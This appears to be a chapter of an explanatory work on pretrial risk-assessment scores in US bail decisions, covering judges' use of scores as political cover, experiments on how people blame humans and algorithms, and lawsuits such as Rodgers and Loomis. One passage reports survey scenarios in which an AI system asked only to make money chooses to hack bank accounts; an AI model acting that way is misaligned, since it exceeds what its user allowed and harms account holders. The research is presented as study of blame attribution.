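The findings also weaken a defence that designers of such tools often use. When researchers found racial bias in a health-care algorithm, its maker replied that the recommendation was "just one of many data elements" available to doctors. Albright points out that recommendations can strongly affect decisions even when people have plenty of other information. Nancy Rubin responded similarly about the score that preceded Lamonte Mims's release, though she also admitted that the score was wrong. The people behind a recommendation can launder their agency by pointing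 to the human who had the final say.

### What the Kentucky study leaves open about blame

Albright observed judges' decisions but not their reasons. One abstract of the study describes recommendations as giving judges "reputational cover", while another mentions only a change in "the cost of certain decisions". McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, quotes Albright as saying that "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature". The direct evidence about blame consists of anecdotes from other places. In New York City, judges routinely said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, a man released on low bail killed someone, and the district attorney faced calls for his removal, partly because the bail had not matched the risk assessment.

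Other explanations fit the Kentucky results. Judges may have found it easier to follow the recommendation than to give even a two-word reason for overriding it. They may also have thought that elected legislators had the right to set bail policy. A judge who follows a law because she accepts its authority isn't trying to avoid blame, but her decisions may look the same as those of a judge who is.

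The recommendation may even have given judges information that the risk levels did not. A judge who heard "moderate" didn't learn the probability of misconduct, so she might have inferred from the law that moderate-risk people were safer than she had assumed. This explanation is less plausible for decisions about people with no risk factors.

The effect also faded. According to The Intercept (2020), the legal scholar Megan Stevenson found that release without bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory, but more than half of the initial improvement had disappeared by the start of 2016. If the law still protected judges from blame, it no longer affected their decisions as much. Dyevre reports that research on another tool, used by Virginia judges at sentencing, also found that its influence declined over time.

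### What judges said about using scores

Esthappan's interviews give more direct evidence of judges' motives. They covered 27 judges, 44% of those assigned to pretrial hearings in the four counties. One, whom Esthappan calls Judge Hall, admitted using the score as "a justification to do something that a victim doesn't want us to do". If a victim wanted the defendant locked up, Hall would explain that the statute and the score guided his decision.

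Most of the hearings Esthappan watched began with the judge announcing that a statistically validated risk assessment guided the day's decisions. When the score was inconvenient, judges began with "despite the" score and briefly assessed the case in moral terms. One judge, Garcia, said she would reject a high score for a 62-year-old caught with a tenth of a gram of crack, because the score reflected a long criminal record. Esthappan later watched her interrupt a public defender who was citing his client's low score, and order detention because the man had carried a gun with an extended magazine.

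Garcia wasn't evading blame when she rejected the low score, because she gave her reason and the defence lawyer could answer it. Hall's practice is more troubling if he would have released the defendant anyway and used the score to end the argument.

Judges in two of the counties had to stand for re-election. In one of these, judges spoke of a rule, named after the local newspaper, that they should avoid appearing in it the next day. They feared attention for releasing someone who then committed a crime, but worried little about attention for jailing someone harmless. Esthappan concludes that a judge takes a political risk by releasing someone despite a high score but faces no political consequences for jailing someone despite a low one.

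Esthappan argues that judges mainly use the scores to legitimise harsh decisions. The interviews are weaker evidence for this than for selective use, since Hall's example involved leniency. They record what judges said about their habits, but not how often judges cited the scores or what they would have decided without them. Esthappan suggests analysing courtroom transcripts to find out.

### When a score makes judges lenient and when it makes them harsh

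In Kentucky, recommendations seem to have made judges more lenient, whereas Esthappan emphasises harshness. The two findings are compatible if the protection a judge gets depends on what the tool recommends:

| | She releases him and he offends | She jails him |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | She takes the blame alone | Few people ask whether it was necessary |
| Recommendation to release | She can say she followed the policy | Few people object that she departed from it |
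| Recommendation to detain | Critics can say she ignored a warning | The tool supports her |

Bryce McLaughlin and Jann Spiess model the bottom row in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. Suppose that jailing a man who would have behaved does harm D and releasing one who offends does harm H. If p is the chance that he will offend, a judge who wants to minimise harm should jail him when

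p > D / (D + H)

(This differs slightly from the earlier formula for a grid, because here jail counts as a harm only if the man would have behaved.) Now suppose that she would suffer an extra personal cost, E, if she released him against a recommendation to detain and he offended. She will then jail him when

p > D / (D + H + E)

If D is 1 and H is 4, she should jail anyone with a risk above 20%. If E is 5, she will jail anyone above 10%. If she puts a man's risk at 15% after considering the recommendation and everything else she knows, she will jail him even though she believes that releasing him would do less harm.

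McLaughlin and Spiess prove that when judges have more to lose personally, they follow the recommendation more often and their decisions get no better, and usually get worse. For instance, a judge may know that a defendant's sister will drive him to court, but be too worried about the tool's warning to act on that knowledge. In some settings, no recommendation would be better than any.

As a remedy, they suggest that the tool recommend detention less often, or make no recommendation in borderline cases. They also prove that a tool with this second option can be designed so that a judge using it does at least as well as either the judge or the tool alone, provided the lack of a recommendation doesn't also count against her if she releases someone.

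McLaughlin and Spiess's model does not fully explain what happened in Kentucky. They think judges will face little penalty for jailing a defendant against a recommendation to release him, because no one learns what he would have done outside jail. So if judges cared only about the penalty for departing from advice, a recommendation to release would have little effect beyond the information it gave them. In Albright's theory, judges also face a smaller penalty for a bad release if they followed such a recommendation than if they had received no advice.

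If judges use the tool to avoid blame, its recommendations should therefore increase leniency most when a recognised authority, such as a legislature, recommends release for most defendants and the charges are minor. They should increase detention when the tool recommends jail, as they did in the mid-Atlantic city. A low score is less useful to a judge when the charge is frightening, because newspapers are unlikely to accept the score as an excuse. The same judge may cite the law to release a shoplifter and set aside a low score to jail a man with a gun. After the law changed, Kentucky judges still required money bail from about half of the low- and moderate-risk defendants, so they could have made many such exceptions.

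### The case for political cover

Protecting judges from some blame may be a good thing. The law presumes release, but fear of bad press pushes judges toward jailing defendants. Even a careful judge will eventually release someone who commits a crime, and many people will blame her although she did nothing wrong. If a recommendation protects her from that blame, she can follow the law with less fear.

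Legislators also share responsibility for a threshold they chose. Suppose a judge tells a victim, "The law recommends release at this score, and I found no reason to depart from it." If she did look for a reason, she isn't using the tool to avoid blame. The victim can question the legislators about the threshold and the judge about how she looked for reasons to depart from it.

But a recommendation also protects judges from blame they deserve. The false score in Mims's case would have given the same excuse to a judge who never opened the packet as to one who read every page. If a release goes badly, the judge can say she followed the legislators' recommendation, and the legislators can avoid blame too by saying she was free to override it.

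The benefits may also be smaller than Kentucky's first two years suggest. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* reports that reforms built around risk tools in Kentucky and Virginia had little or no effect on incarceration rates. More people can go home without money bail while the jail population barely changes, because some of them would have paid the bail anyway. But release without money bail makes a large difference to people who can't pay. McKay describes Keith White, a Kentucky man who spent 83 days in jail before his trial in 2018 because he couldn't pay $7,500.

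### Do good effects excuse a hidden reason?

The good effects of a lenient recommendation can justify having it, but they don't excuse a judge who hides his reasons. Suppose Judge Hall would release a man whatever his score, because he thinks the man won't go near the victim again. If the judge tells the victim only that he relies on the score, she has no reason to argue. If he gives his real reason, she can tell him that the man was outside her house last night. Even if most such releases turn out well, a judge who hides his reasons loses a chance to catch the ones that won't.

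Sharing responsibility with the legislature also doesn't reduce the blame a judge deserves for her own carelessness. The recommendation changes only how much blame she can expect from the public, which may be more or less than she deserves.

To check whether a judge is using the score to avoid blame, an investigator could read transcripts from a few hundred of her hearings. If she cites the score whenever it supports her decision and dismisses it whenever it doesn't, it may not be influencing her much. This pattern wouldn't prove that she is hiding anything, since an honest judge who treats the score as one factor among several will also mention it more often when it supports her decision.

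Once the officer corrects the record, Tobin's lawyer can test this more directly by returning to court with the new score of 3 and asking for Tobin's release. If the judge jailed him because of the original score of 5, she should now reconsider. If she keeps him in jail for another reason she already had at the first hearing, she should have given it then.

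## Checking one's verdict against how people assign blame

Suppose an investigator has reviewed the first version of Tobin's case. She thinks the pretrial officer deserves most of the blame, for missing the dismissal, and the judge deserves some, for treating a score of 5 as a reason for jail. Before signing her report, she might ask whether she has been fair. People may blame a judge more, or less, for trusting a computer than for taking the same bad advice from a colleague, and the investigator may share that tendency without noticing it. Researchers have run experiments on whether people judge the two cases differently, several of them about courts, and the results do not all agree.

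### Eight questions about bail

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, asked Americans about bail decisions in Broward County, Florida. They drew 100 defendants from the COMPAS records that ProPublica published. They converted scores of 1 to 5 into advice to grant bail and scores of 6 to 10 into advice to deny it.

In one experiment, 200 people read that new judges alternated between advice from an AI program and advice from a human judge the court had hired as an adviser. In the other, 194 people read that the AI program and human judges took turns making the decisions themselves, an arrangement that no real court had tried. Each person read the cases of eight defendants, half handled by the AI program and half by a human, and learned whether each defendant committed a new crime within two years. They then rated statements about the adviser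 or decision-maker from −3 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree).

| Sense of responsibility | What the statement said about the AI program or human | Ratings of the AI program compared with the human |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Has the job of protecting the defendant's rights | Lower |
| Authority | Has the authority to prevent further offences | Lower |
| Power | Has the skills the job needs | Lower |
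| Obligation | Should ensure that the defendant's rights are protected | Lower |
| Answerability | Should justify the advice or decision | Slightly lower for advisers, similar for decision-makers |
| Cause | Brought about what happened | Similar |
| Blame or praise | Deserves blame or praise for it | Similar blame, but less praise for AI decision-makers |
| Liability | Should compensate those harmed | Similar |

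Answerability got the highest ratings for both the AI program and the human. The four senses of responsibility about the job itself came next, and on these the human scored at least 0.2 points higher than the AI program. Blame and liability got the lowest ratings. The finding of "similar blame" is therefore weaker than it sounds, because people were about equally reluctant to blame either.

People assigned more of every kind of responsibility when the defendant got bail than when he didn't, and the difference was especially large for cause and blame. This fits the judges' fear that releases will attract more criticism than detentions. About half of the respondents rated statements about protecting the defendant's rights, as in some of the table's examples, and the rest rated statements about preventing new crimes. Ratings were slightly higher for the statements about rights, except on answerability.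 Lima and colleagues suggest this is because people see that a judge directly controls whether someone goes to jail, whereas a later crime also depends on the police and the defendant's own choice.

The investigator cannot use the survey to compare Tobin's judge with the score. In the experiment about advice, respondents rated only the adviser, not the judge who took the advice, and nobody rated a judge and a tool against each other in the same case. Every judge in the stories also followed the advice, because ProPublica's records do not show what the judges did. The survey therefore leaves out cases where the judge rejects the advice, which are contentious and common. Dyevre reports that judges in one real trial followed the PSA's recommendations only 70% of the time. The respondents were also unrepresentative of the country. About two thirds were under 35, and nearly 60% called themselves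 liberal, compared with a third nationally.

### The path model of blame

Lima and colleagues interpret their results using the path model of blame, which the psychologist Bertram Malle and two colleagues published in 2014. In this model, blaming is a series of judgments. Someone notices that an event has violated a norm and asks whether a particular agent caused it. If not, that agent gets little or no blame. If so, the person asks whether the agent acted intentionally. Blame for an intentional act depends on the agent's reasons, while blame for an unintentional one depends on whether the agent should have prevented the event and could have.

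The officer in Tobin's case did not mean to report a false charge. People who follow these steps will therefore ask whether checking the record was her job, and whether she had the time and access to do it. A careful investigator asks much the same questions. But the path model describes how people reach a verdict, and they can make mistakes at any step, for instance by assuming that a judge could have caught an error when her file contained no sign of it.

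The model fits the bail survey less neatly than Lima and colleagues suggest. They argue that people blamed the AI program and the human alike because they saw both as equally causal. But causation is only an early step in the model. The same respondents thought the AI program had less of an obligation to prevent the harm and less of the skill needed to do so. Under the model, they should therefore have blamed it less if the harm was unintentional. They may have based blame on causation alone, or they may have blamed both so little that any difference was hard to detect.

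### Sharing a mistake with a machine

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which a total of 1,801 people read about two-member teams that processed bank loans. An audit found that the team had made a mistake, but nothing in the story showed which member was at fault. Respondents used a slider to divide 100 points of responsibility between an employee and a teammate, who was either another employee or an AI system. In some versions, respondents imagined being the employee.

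| People in the experiment | Mistake | Employee | Employee's share with a human teammate | Employee's share with an AI teammate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 302 | Discriminatory lending | The respondent | 41 | 48 |
| 602 | Falsified client finances | Someone else | 51 | 65 |
| | Wrong file numbers | Someone else | 54 | 65 |
| 296 | Loans that clients couldn't repay | The respondent | 48 | 59 |
| 601 | Discriminatory lending | The respondent | 45 | 56 |
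| | Discriminatory lending | Someone else | 55 | 64 |

People always gave the employee a larger share of the responsibility when the teammate was an AI, whether the harm was serious or trivial. They even took more responsibility themselves. If judges and pretrial officers react the same way, an officer's feeling that a wrong score was all her fault is weak evidence that it was.

Nyilasy and colleagues think the reason is that people see the human as freer to choose. In the experiment with 602 people, this perception accounted for about 44% of the effect. The researchers regard an even split as the rational answer, since the stories gave no reason to suspect either teammate. That probably doesn't make the uneven split a mistake, because an employee who can question and overrule a program has more control than the program does, and control is a proper ground for blame. The split becomes unfair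 when the employee is officially free to overrule the program but can't do so in practice.

Avery (2022) studied that unfair kind of case in *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*. In one set of experiments, a machine hands a task over to a human and harm follows. One story involved a semi-autonomous car, and another involved a racially biased bail decision that an algorithm had helped to make. People assigned most of the fault to the human, even when the handover left that person in a position where probably nobody could have met a reasonable standard of care. When one human handed over to another, people divided the fault equally. Avery calls this pattern "fumble bias", which is what we would expect if people readily put a human in the moral crumple zone.

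Avery disagrees with Nyilasy's team about the cause. Avery found that people assigned more fault to whichever party they thought more capable of moral judgment. Nyilasy and colleagues measured something similar, including whether the teammate could tell right from wrong, and found that it did not explain their effect. The difference matters to the investigator because people who blame the human for being freer to act are at least applying the control condition, though they may misjudge how free she was. If they blame her because she is the only moral agent involved, they may do so however little control she had.

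### When the judge follows or rejects the advice

None of these experiments varied whether a judge took the tool's advice, but Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy did so in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*. They told 2,765 Americans about a judge who gave a repeat drunk driver probation instead of prison. The man then drove drunk again and killed a pedestrian. In some versions, the judge decided alone. In others, an algorithm, a probation officer or both had advised either probation or prison, so the judge had either followed the advice or gone against it.

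Compared with a judge who decided alone, people blamed the judge about 9 points more out of 100 for following the algorithm and about 6 points more for rejecting it. This does not fit the idea that a tool gives judges cover, under which people would blame a judge less for following it and more for defying it. Blame did not differ significantly when the advice came from the probation officer instead of the algorithm. In a further sample of 1,423 people, neither increase was large enough to rule out chance, so the advice seems to have had little effect on the judge's blame either way. People also blamed the algorithm when it had recommended probation, but they did not blame the judge any less as a result.

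People disagreed in ways the averages don't show. Among those who read that the judge had rejected the algorithm's advice, people with the most trust in experts blamed the judge about a third more than people with the least. Among those who read that the judge had followed the advice, people who thought the judge should have relied more on his or her own judgment tended to assign more blame, though Ozer and colleagues caution that this result is not very robust.

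Kentucky's judges seem to have behaved as though a recommendation would protect them, and several of Esthappan's judges spoke that way. They may have been wrong about the public. But a judge who fears a newspaper or an election opponent has a different audience in mind from strangers who read a neutral paragraph containing all the relevant facts. A low score would also do little to protect a judge from blame when a drunk driver kills someone. Ozer and colleagues did not test the case of a shoplifter whom the law recommended releasing, or of a harmless man whom a judge had jailed because of a high score.

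People might also answer a survey differently from how they would act, so Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, let people punish real decision-makers at their own expense. The decision-makers had chosen between keeping 100 points, worth four pence each, and keeping 60 while a charity got 40. Some had first read advice urging either choice, written by a person or by the language model GPT-4. Then 633 Americans could each spend up to 20 points on punishing a decision-maker, who lost three points for every point spent. A random tenth of the punishers had one of their choices carried out.

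People spent an average of 5.4 points punishing someone who had been selfish without any advice, 4.3 if the person had followed selfish advice, and 6.1 if the person had ignored advice to be generous. Punishment did not differ significantly between advice from a human and advice from GPT-4. But when the same people divided responsibility between the decision-maker and an adviser whose selfish advice had been followed, they assigned 38% to a human adviser and 36% to GPT-4. That gap is small, and Leib and colleagues treat it as exploratory.

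Following bad advice reduced punishment by about a fifth in Leib's experiment, but it did not protect the judge in the drunk-driving story. The decision-makers in Leib's experiment were ordinary people who had been tempted. A judge's job requires independent judgment, so people may not accept "I was advised to" as an excuse. Leib's punishers also saw all ten combinations of advice and behaviour, which drew their attention to the advice, whereas Ozer's respondents each read one story.

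A research summary from MIT, *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022), conflicts more directly with Ozer's results. People judged stories about courts, hiring, university admissions and healthcare in which a human made a decision that looked racially biased. They held that human less responsible if an AI system had contributed, by about the same amount as if another human had given advice.

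The path model suggests a way to reconcile the two findings, though nobody has tested this explanation. When a decision looks racist, people wonder about the decision-maker's reasons, and a machine's advice provides an innocent one. In the drunk-driving story, nobody suspects the judge of wanting a pedestrian to die. People ask whether the judge should and could have prevented the death, and the judge has a duty to think about that risk even when advised to grant probation.

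### Who chose the harmful act

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) report five experiments with nearly 700 people from Britain and the United States. Participants considered scenarios in which a user and an AI system both contributed to the hacking of bank accounts, and the researchers varied how much the user decided. Participants rated the user and the AI from 0 to 100 for causation, blame and how far each could have foreseen the result.

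When a user told an AI system to make money by hacking, people rated the user's blame at 87 and the AI system's at 47. When the user asked it only to make money and the AI system chose to hack, the ratings were 50 for the user and 74 for the AI system. Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles. A person who hacked accounts on an AI system's orders was rated 87 and the AI system 57, so people did not accept obedience to a machine as much of an excuse. When the AI system asked the person only to make money and the person decided to hack, the person was rated 94 and the AI system about 25.

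A judge who receives a PSA score is more like the user who gives the orders than the one who asks for money and ignores how it is obtained, because the PSA cannot jail anyone. These results therefore suggest that people would blame her more than the tool. They may not apply to bail decisions, though, because hacking is a deliberate crime and a mistaken bail order usually is not.

Carro and Lagnado's results are more worrying for anyone who has to judge several contributors. When they added a developer who had skipped the security tests, people put less blame on the user, who had asked only for money, even though in this version the user had also left the AI system unsupervised. Their ratings of the AI system barely changed. When the story instead described the AI system as two parts, a language model and a tool that carried out its plans, the user's blame fell from 50 to 28. A separate sample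 read that version, but the drop is large. Respondents could have given everyone 100, yet they still behaved as if blame were a fixed amount to be divided, a view that Michael Zimmerman rejected.

### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement may come from how researchers asked the question.

| Experiments | How people assigned responsibility | What the researchers compared | Main result |
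|---|---|---|---|
| Lima and colleagues | Separate ratings | An AI program and a human in the same job | Similar blame |
| Nyilasy and colleagues | Division of a fixed total | An employee with an AI or a human teammate | Larger share for the employee with AI |
| Ozer and colleagues | Separate ratings | A judge with and without advice | Little reliable difference |
| Leib and colleagues | Paying to punish | People who took AI or human advice | Similar punishment |
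| Carro and Lagnado | Separate ratings | A user and an AI system in the same crime | Depends on who chose to hack |

When people must divide a fixed total of responsibility, one person's share can grow even though nobody blames that person more. Suppose a respondent would give each of two careless employees 60 out of 100 for blame, but only 35 to an AI system that made the same mistake. She would split responsibility evenly between the two employees, but if one employee were paired with the AI system, she would give the employee 60/95, or 63%. Her opinion of the employee has not changed, yet that share is close to what Nyilasy and colleagues found when people judged someone else. Ozer's respondents rated the judge separately, so they could blame the algorithm without blaming the judge any less.

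This cannot be the whole explanation, because people who blamed AI and humans equally, as in the bail survey, would also split a fixed total of blame evenly. Lima's respondents compared an AI program with a human who did the same job in another case, while Nyilasy's compared two teammates, one of whom could presumably overrule the other. People may think a machine is as blameworthy as a person doing the same job and still expect a person working with it to monitor it.

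An investigator who wants to know whether Tobin's judge is to blame should therefore prefer experiments with separate ratings. None of these experiments fits this case exactly. A study that did would have people rate the judge, the officer, the county and the score separately after a mistaken detention, with some judges following the recommendation and others overriding it.

### Whether public opinion can settle who is responsible

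If someone ran that study and 80% of people blamed the judge, some philosophers would treat the result as evidence about responsibility itself. P. F. Strawson argued in 1962 that holding people responsible is bound up with attitudes such as resentment and gratitude, and that the practice as a whole needs no outside justification. If he is right, it would be odd to say that settled attitudes everyone shares were wrong.

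Lima and colleagues describe morality as something people have made to serve social goals. They acknowledge the arguments that AI cannot deserve blame, but suggest that if the public keeps blaming AI systems, holding those systems responsible alongside their makers and users may be inevitable. The law also depends partly on ordinary judgment, since, as Carro and Lagnado point out, legal decisions about what caused a harm often rest on common sense.

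But people can be wrong by standards they accept themselves. Hardly anyone thinks it fair to blame a person for what she could not have known or prevented, and Strawson's own account allows such excuses. Yet Avery's respondents put most of the fault on people whom the handover had left with little chance of succeeding. In a final experiment, Avery found that teaching people about handovers might partly correct this. If people change their minds when they learn how little the human could do, they are treating their earlier verdict as a mistake.

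The effect of splitting the AI system in two is even harder to defend. A user does not become less blameworthy because a story mentions two components instead of one. At least one of the two average verdicts must be wrong, and a survey cannot show which. Survey respondents also react quickly to a short story, without hearing witnesses or having to explain their answer to the person they blamed.

Shared expectations matter more when the question is what someone's job requires. A judge's duty to think for herself comes partly from law and partly from what people expect of the office, and some of Ozer's respondents stressed this duty. Their view gives some support to blaming a judge who merely reads out a score, but whether Tobin's judge did so depends on what happened at the hearing. People in the bail survey wanted reasons above all, which is reassuring, but the state would owe Tobin its reasons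 even if they had not cared.

The investigator can use the experiments to test her own verdict. She might imagine that an experienced clerk, instead of the PSA, had told the judge that Tobin was a 5 out of 6. If she would forgive the judge for believing the clerk, she needs a reason to blame the judge more for believing the score. She may have one, since the PSA report listed the nine answers and the judge could have asked about them. She should also write down what the officer did wrong before she considers the judge, and check that she still blames the officer as much after she has added the prosecutor, the county and the people who built the database.

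## Making someone answer: courts, laws and oversight

The investigator's report on Tobin's case cannot by itself release a prisoner, pay a grieving family or rewrite a grid. Somebody has to take the findings to a court, a legislature or an employer that can act on them. Edward French's family and Tobin would take different routes, and most of those routes end sooner than either would expect.

One way to compare the routes is to ask whether each requires someone who knows what went wrong to give reasons to someone with the power to act on them. This is separate from whether the route provides compensation.

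### Suing the judge

US judges have absolute immunity from damages for their judicial acts, even careless or malicious ones. They lose it only if they act with no jurisdiction at all or do something that isn't judging, such as firing an employee. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978). In 1971, an Indiana judge, Harold Stump, had approved a mother's petition to have her 15-year-old daughter sterilised, without holding a hearing. The girl thought she was having her appendix out and learned the truth only after she had married. She sued, and the Court ruled that she could not recover damages from Stump. A bail ruling is also a judicial act, so neither Tobin nor French's family could win damages from the judge.

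The usual defence of this rule is that every case has a loser, and if losers could sue, judges would rule to avoid lawsuits. Appeals are supposed to correct judges' mistakes instead. The argument is stronger than usual in bail cases. French's family can prove a death, but a man jailed needlessly can seldom prove that he would have behaved if released. Most damages would therefore be for releasing people, which would add to the pressure to detain that newspapers already create. The defence is weakest in its reliance on appeals, because an appeal may free Tobin but cannot help French.

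Immunity protects a judge's money, not her rulings or her job, since higher courts can still reverse her and disciplinary bodies or voters can remove her. But other people in the case have protection too:

| Possible defendant | What usually stops a claim for damages |
|---|---|
| Prosecutor | Absolute immunity for work as an advocate, which includes asking for detention |
| Pretrial officer | Several federal appeals courts extend the judge's immunity to staff who prepare reports for her |
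| County | Federal civil rights law makes it pay for its own policies and customs, not for an employee's slip |
| Developer | Product law may not cover a formula, and the judge's decision comes between the score and the harm |

### What a victim's family can try

The leading case on releases that end in murder, *Martinez v. California* (1980), concerns parole. A man whom California had paroled killed a 15-year-old girl five months later, and her parents sued the officials who had released him. The Supreme Court upheld a state law giving those officials immunity and added that the death was too remote from the parole decision to support a federal claim. A family like French's can apply to the state's fund for crime victims, which may help with funeral expenses or lost financial support. The fund doesn't require anyone to be at fault, so nobody has to explain the release decision.

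On 5 April 2017, New Jersey police arrested Jules Black for possessing a gun as a convicted felon. A court released him the next day without money bail. Three days later, he allegedly murdered June Rodgers's 26-year-old son, Christian. Rodgers blamed the release on a low PSA score and sued the tool's developer, a foundation now called Arnold Ventures. She sued under New Jersey's product liability law, which can make a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product without proof of carelessness. She argued that the PSA was defective because it took no account of gun possession or sex crimes.

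The judge dismissed her case in 2019. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey's *Rodgers v. Laura and John Arnold Foundation* gives three reasons:

1. The PSA is not a product. It is neither a physical object nor something similar, such as electricity, and nobody sells it.
2. It consists of information and guidance, which the First Amendment protects as speech.
3. Rodgers had not plausibly alleged that the PSA was the legal cause of the death, because a judge must consider much else and may reject the recommendation.

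The appeals court agreed in 2020 that the PSA is not a product. Krause (2020), in *June Rodgers v. Christopher Christie*, wrote for the court that the law applies to defective products, "not to anything that causes harm or fails to achieve its ...". The court did not need to decide the point about causation. Its opinion is not binding precedent, and it relied partly on a point Rodgers did not dispute, that the PSA is not distributed commercially. A family suing over COMPAS could dispute that point, because COMPAS is sold commercially.

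Arnold Ventures' *Federal Lawsuit Challenging New Jersey Bail Reform Dismissed* (2019) quoted the lower court's statement that the PSA "merely informs a judge's decision". That understates the influence that recommendations had on judges in Kentucky. A court could acknowledge such influence and still hold that the judge's free choice breaks the chain of legal causation. Because judicial immunity protects the judge, neither she nor the developer would then pay damages.

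Because the case was dismissed early, nobody from the foundation had to explain under oath why the formula leaves out gun possession. Rodgers may have lost the chance to hear that explanation, as well as money. New Jersey's 2022 change to its recommendations for gun charges dealt with part of her complaint, but it didn't require anyone to decide who had been at fault.

Courts have since become more willing to treat software as a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product liability claims against Character.AI, whose chatbot she blamed for her son's suicide. The judge distinguished defects in the app's design from the ideas it expressed. By that reasoning, the PSA's weights might still count as ideas, but a faulty link that copies dismissed charges into every form looks more like a design defect.

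A European Union directive goes further and expressly counts software as a product. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and covers death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, but not loss of liberty itself. A family like the Rodgerses would have a better chance under it than Tobin, though they would still have to prove that a defect caused the death.

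### What a detained person can try

Tobin's best option is to return to the same court. New Jersey lets a court reopen a detention hearing when important information emerges that the parties didn't know about. In Illinois, the judge must ask at each later court date whether detention is still necessary. These rules pass the test because a lawyer who has found the dismissed charge can show it to a judge who can release him. But they work only if somebody finds it and tells the court. A defendant who has no lawyer, or whose pretrial officer corrects the database without telling anyone, may stay in jail without knowing he has a winning argument.

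An appeal is slower and less suited to Tobin's problem. New Jersey gives detained defendants a quick appeal, but the higher court generally considers whether the judge abused her discretion. A judge who relied on a false entry that nobody questioned may well not have abused it. Tobin has a stronger argument against the judge's use of a score of 5 to override advice to release him, because that concerns her reasoning and not the officer's data.

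If Tobin lived in California, a recent ruling would help him in the version of his case where the judge set bail he couldn't pay. According to the San Francisco Public Defender's Office (2026), the state's supreme court held unanimously in *Kowalczyk* that courts cannot use unaffordable bail to detain people accused of misdemeanors or of felonies that are neither violent nor sexual. Public defenders across the state then began filing motions for release. The ruling wouldn't reveal how the false entry got into the records, but it would free Tobin even if no one discovered the error, which makes it a better safeguard than one that depends on good records.

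Getting compensation afterwards is much harder. In the 1970s, Texas deputies held a man named Linnie McCollan over a New Year's weekend because his brother had used his identity. The Supreme Court ruled in *Baker v. McCollan* (1979) that three days in jail under a valid warrant did not violate his constitutional rights, despite the mistake. It later held that an official's negligence alone does not deny someone due process, so the officer's mistake gives Tobin no federal claim. He would have a better case against the county if its leaders had known for a year that dismissed charges were being reported late and had chosen to do nothing, because he could then challenge that choice as a policy. Most state compensation laws won't help him either, since they cover people who were convicted and later cleared.

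Germany, by contrast, compensates people for pretrial detention if a court acquits them or the case ends without a conviction, with exceptions for those who brought the detention on themselves. The rate set in 2020 was €75 a day, plus proven financial losses. At that rate, Tobin would receive €3,150 for his six weeks in detention, before lost wages. He would not have to prove that the officer, the judge or the county did anything wrong. This suits a system that jails people on probabilities, because the public, which benefits from detention, shares the cost of mistaken detentions. But officials can pay these claims for years without investigating what causes them.

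### Warning labels

A court can try to make judges more careful with risk scores instead of compensating people for bad ones. Wisconsin's supreme court tried this in *State v. Loomis* (2016), the sentencing case in which a judge had cited COMPAS. Eric Loomis had been convicted of fleeing the police and driving a car without its owner's consent, charges that arose from a drive-by shooting. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison and five years of supervision.

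Loomis argued that he couldn't check the accuracy of a secret formula, that using the score meant judging him as a member of a group, and that the score improperly took his sex into account. According to *Supervising Automated Decisions* (2023), a critical chapter on the case, the court replied that Loomis could see his own answers and scores, and that outside studies had checked the tool's accuracy. The court also said that the score had not been decisive, and that counting sex made the predictions more accurate for both men and women.

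The court did require a written warning in every presentence report that contains a COMPAS score. The warning must state that the company keeps the weights secret, that the scores describe groups, that some studies have raised concerns about minority defendants, that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that its makers did not design it for sentencing. The rule covers sentencing reports, so a bail judge would see no such warning unless her own court added one.

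It is unclear whether the warnings change any sentences. A court could find out by repeating the Dane County experiment and showing the warning in half of cases. There are two reasons to expect little effect. The warnings don't tell judges how much to discount a score, as the *Harvard Law Review* objected in 2017, and they are identical in every file. A judge who takes them seriously may trust all scores a bit less, but she will discount Tobin's false 5 and another man's correct 5 by the same amount.

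*Supervising Automated Decisions* argues that a judge who doesn't know the reasons for a prediction can't tell how much weight to give it beside everything else she knows. COMPAS, for example, asks about jobs and schooling, so a judge who treats a man's unemployment as a further concern on top of his high score may be counting it twice. The chapter doesn't oppose formulas as such, and cites a 1943 study in which a two-factor equation predicted students' grades slightly better than counsellors did. But it holds that human supervision cannot make up for an unfit tool, so courts should keep such tools out.

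*Loomis* fails the test because the company knows the weights but doesn't have to explain them to the judge, who has the power to decide. The PSA does better because its entire formula is public.

### Charlotte after the killing of Iryna Zarutska

On 22 August 2025, a man stabbed 23-year-old Iryna Zarutska, a Ukrainian refugee, to death on a light rail train in Charlotte, North Carolina. Police arrested Decarlos Brown Jr. Seven months earlier, officers making a welfare check had arrested him for misusing 911. According to the Washington Examiner's *Judge who released Charlotte light rail killer has history of addiction activism*, Brown, who had a diagnosis of schizophrenia, told the officers that "man-made" material in his body was controlling his movements. Magistrate Teresa Stokes released him on a written promise to return to court.

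Ten Republican members of Congress asked the county's chief district judge, Roy Wiggins, to begin removing Stokes from office. The Washington Times reported that they relied on a state law that allows removal for "willful and persistent failure" to perform duties. One release for a minor charge is hardly persistent failure. What Stokes knew in January about Brown's record and state of mind could show that the release was unjustified, but the later stabbing cannot. At a removal hearing, she would at least have been asked for her reasons. Blame soon spread to a former governor, Roy Cooper. According to WSOC-TV, the leader of the state Senate, Phil Berger, demanded to know why Cooper had never published a list of people released early from prison. Cooper's spokesperson replied by pointing to his record of signing tough crime laws.

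Stokes may have had no risk score to follow or ignore. Charlotte is in Mecklenburg County, which uses the PSA, and the county still lists such assessments among the work of its pretrial staff (Mecklenburg County, 2026). But *Study* (Smith, 2019) describes a procedure in which the county's magistrates made their decisions without a score. That procedure may have changed by January 2025.

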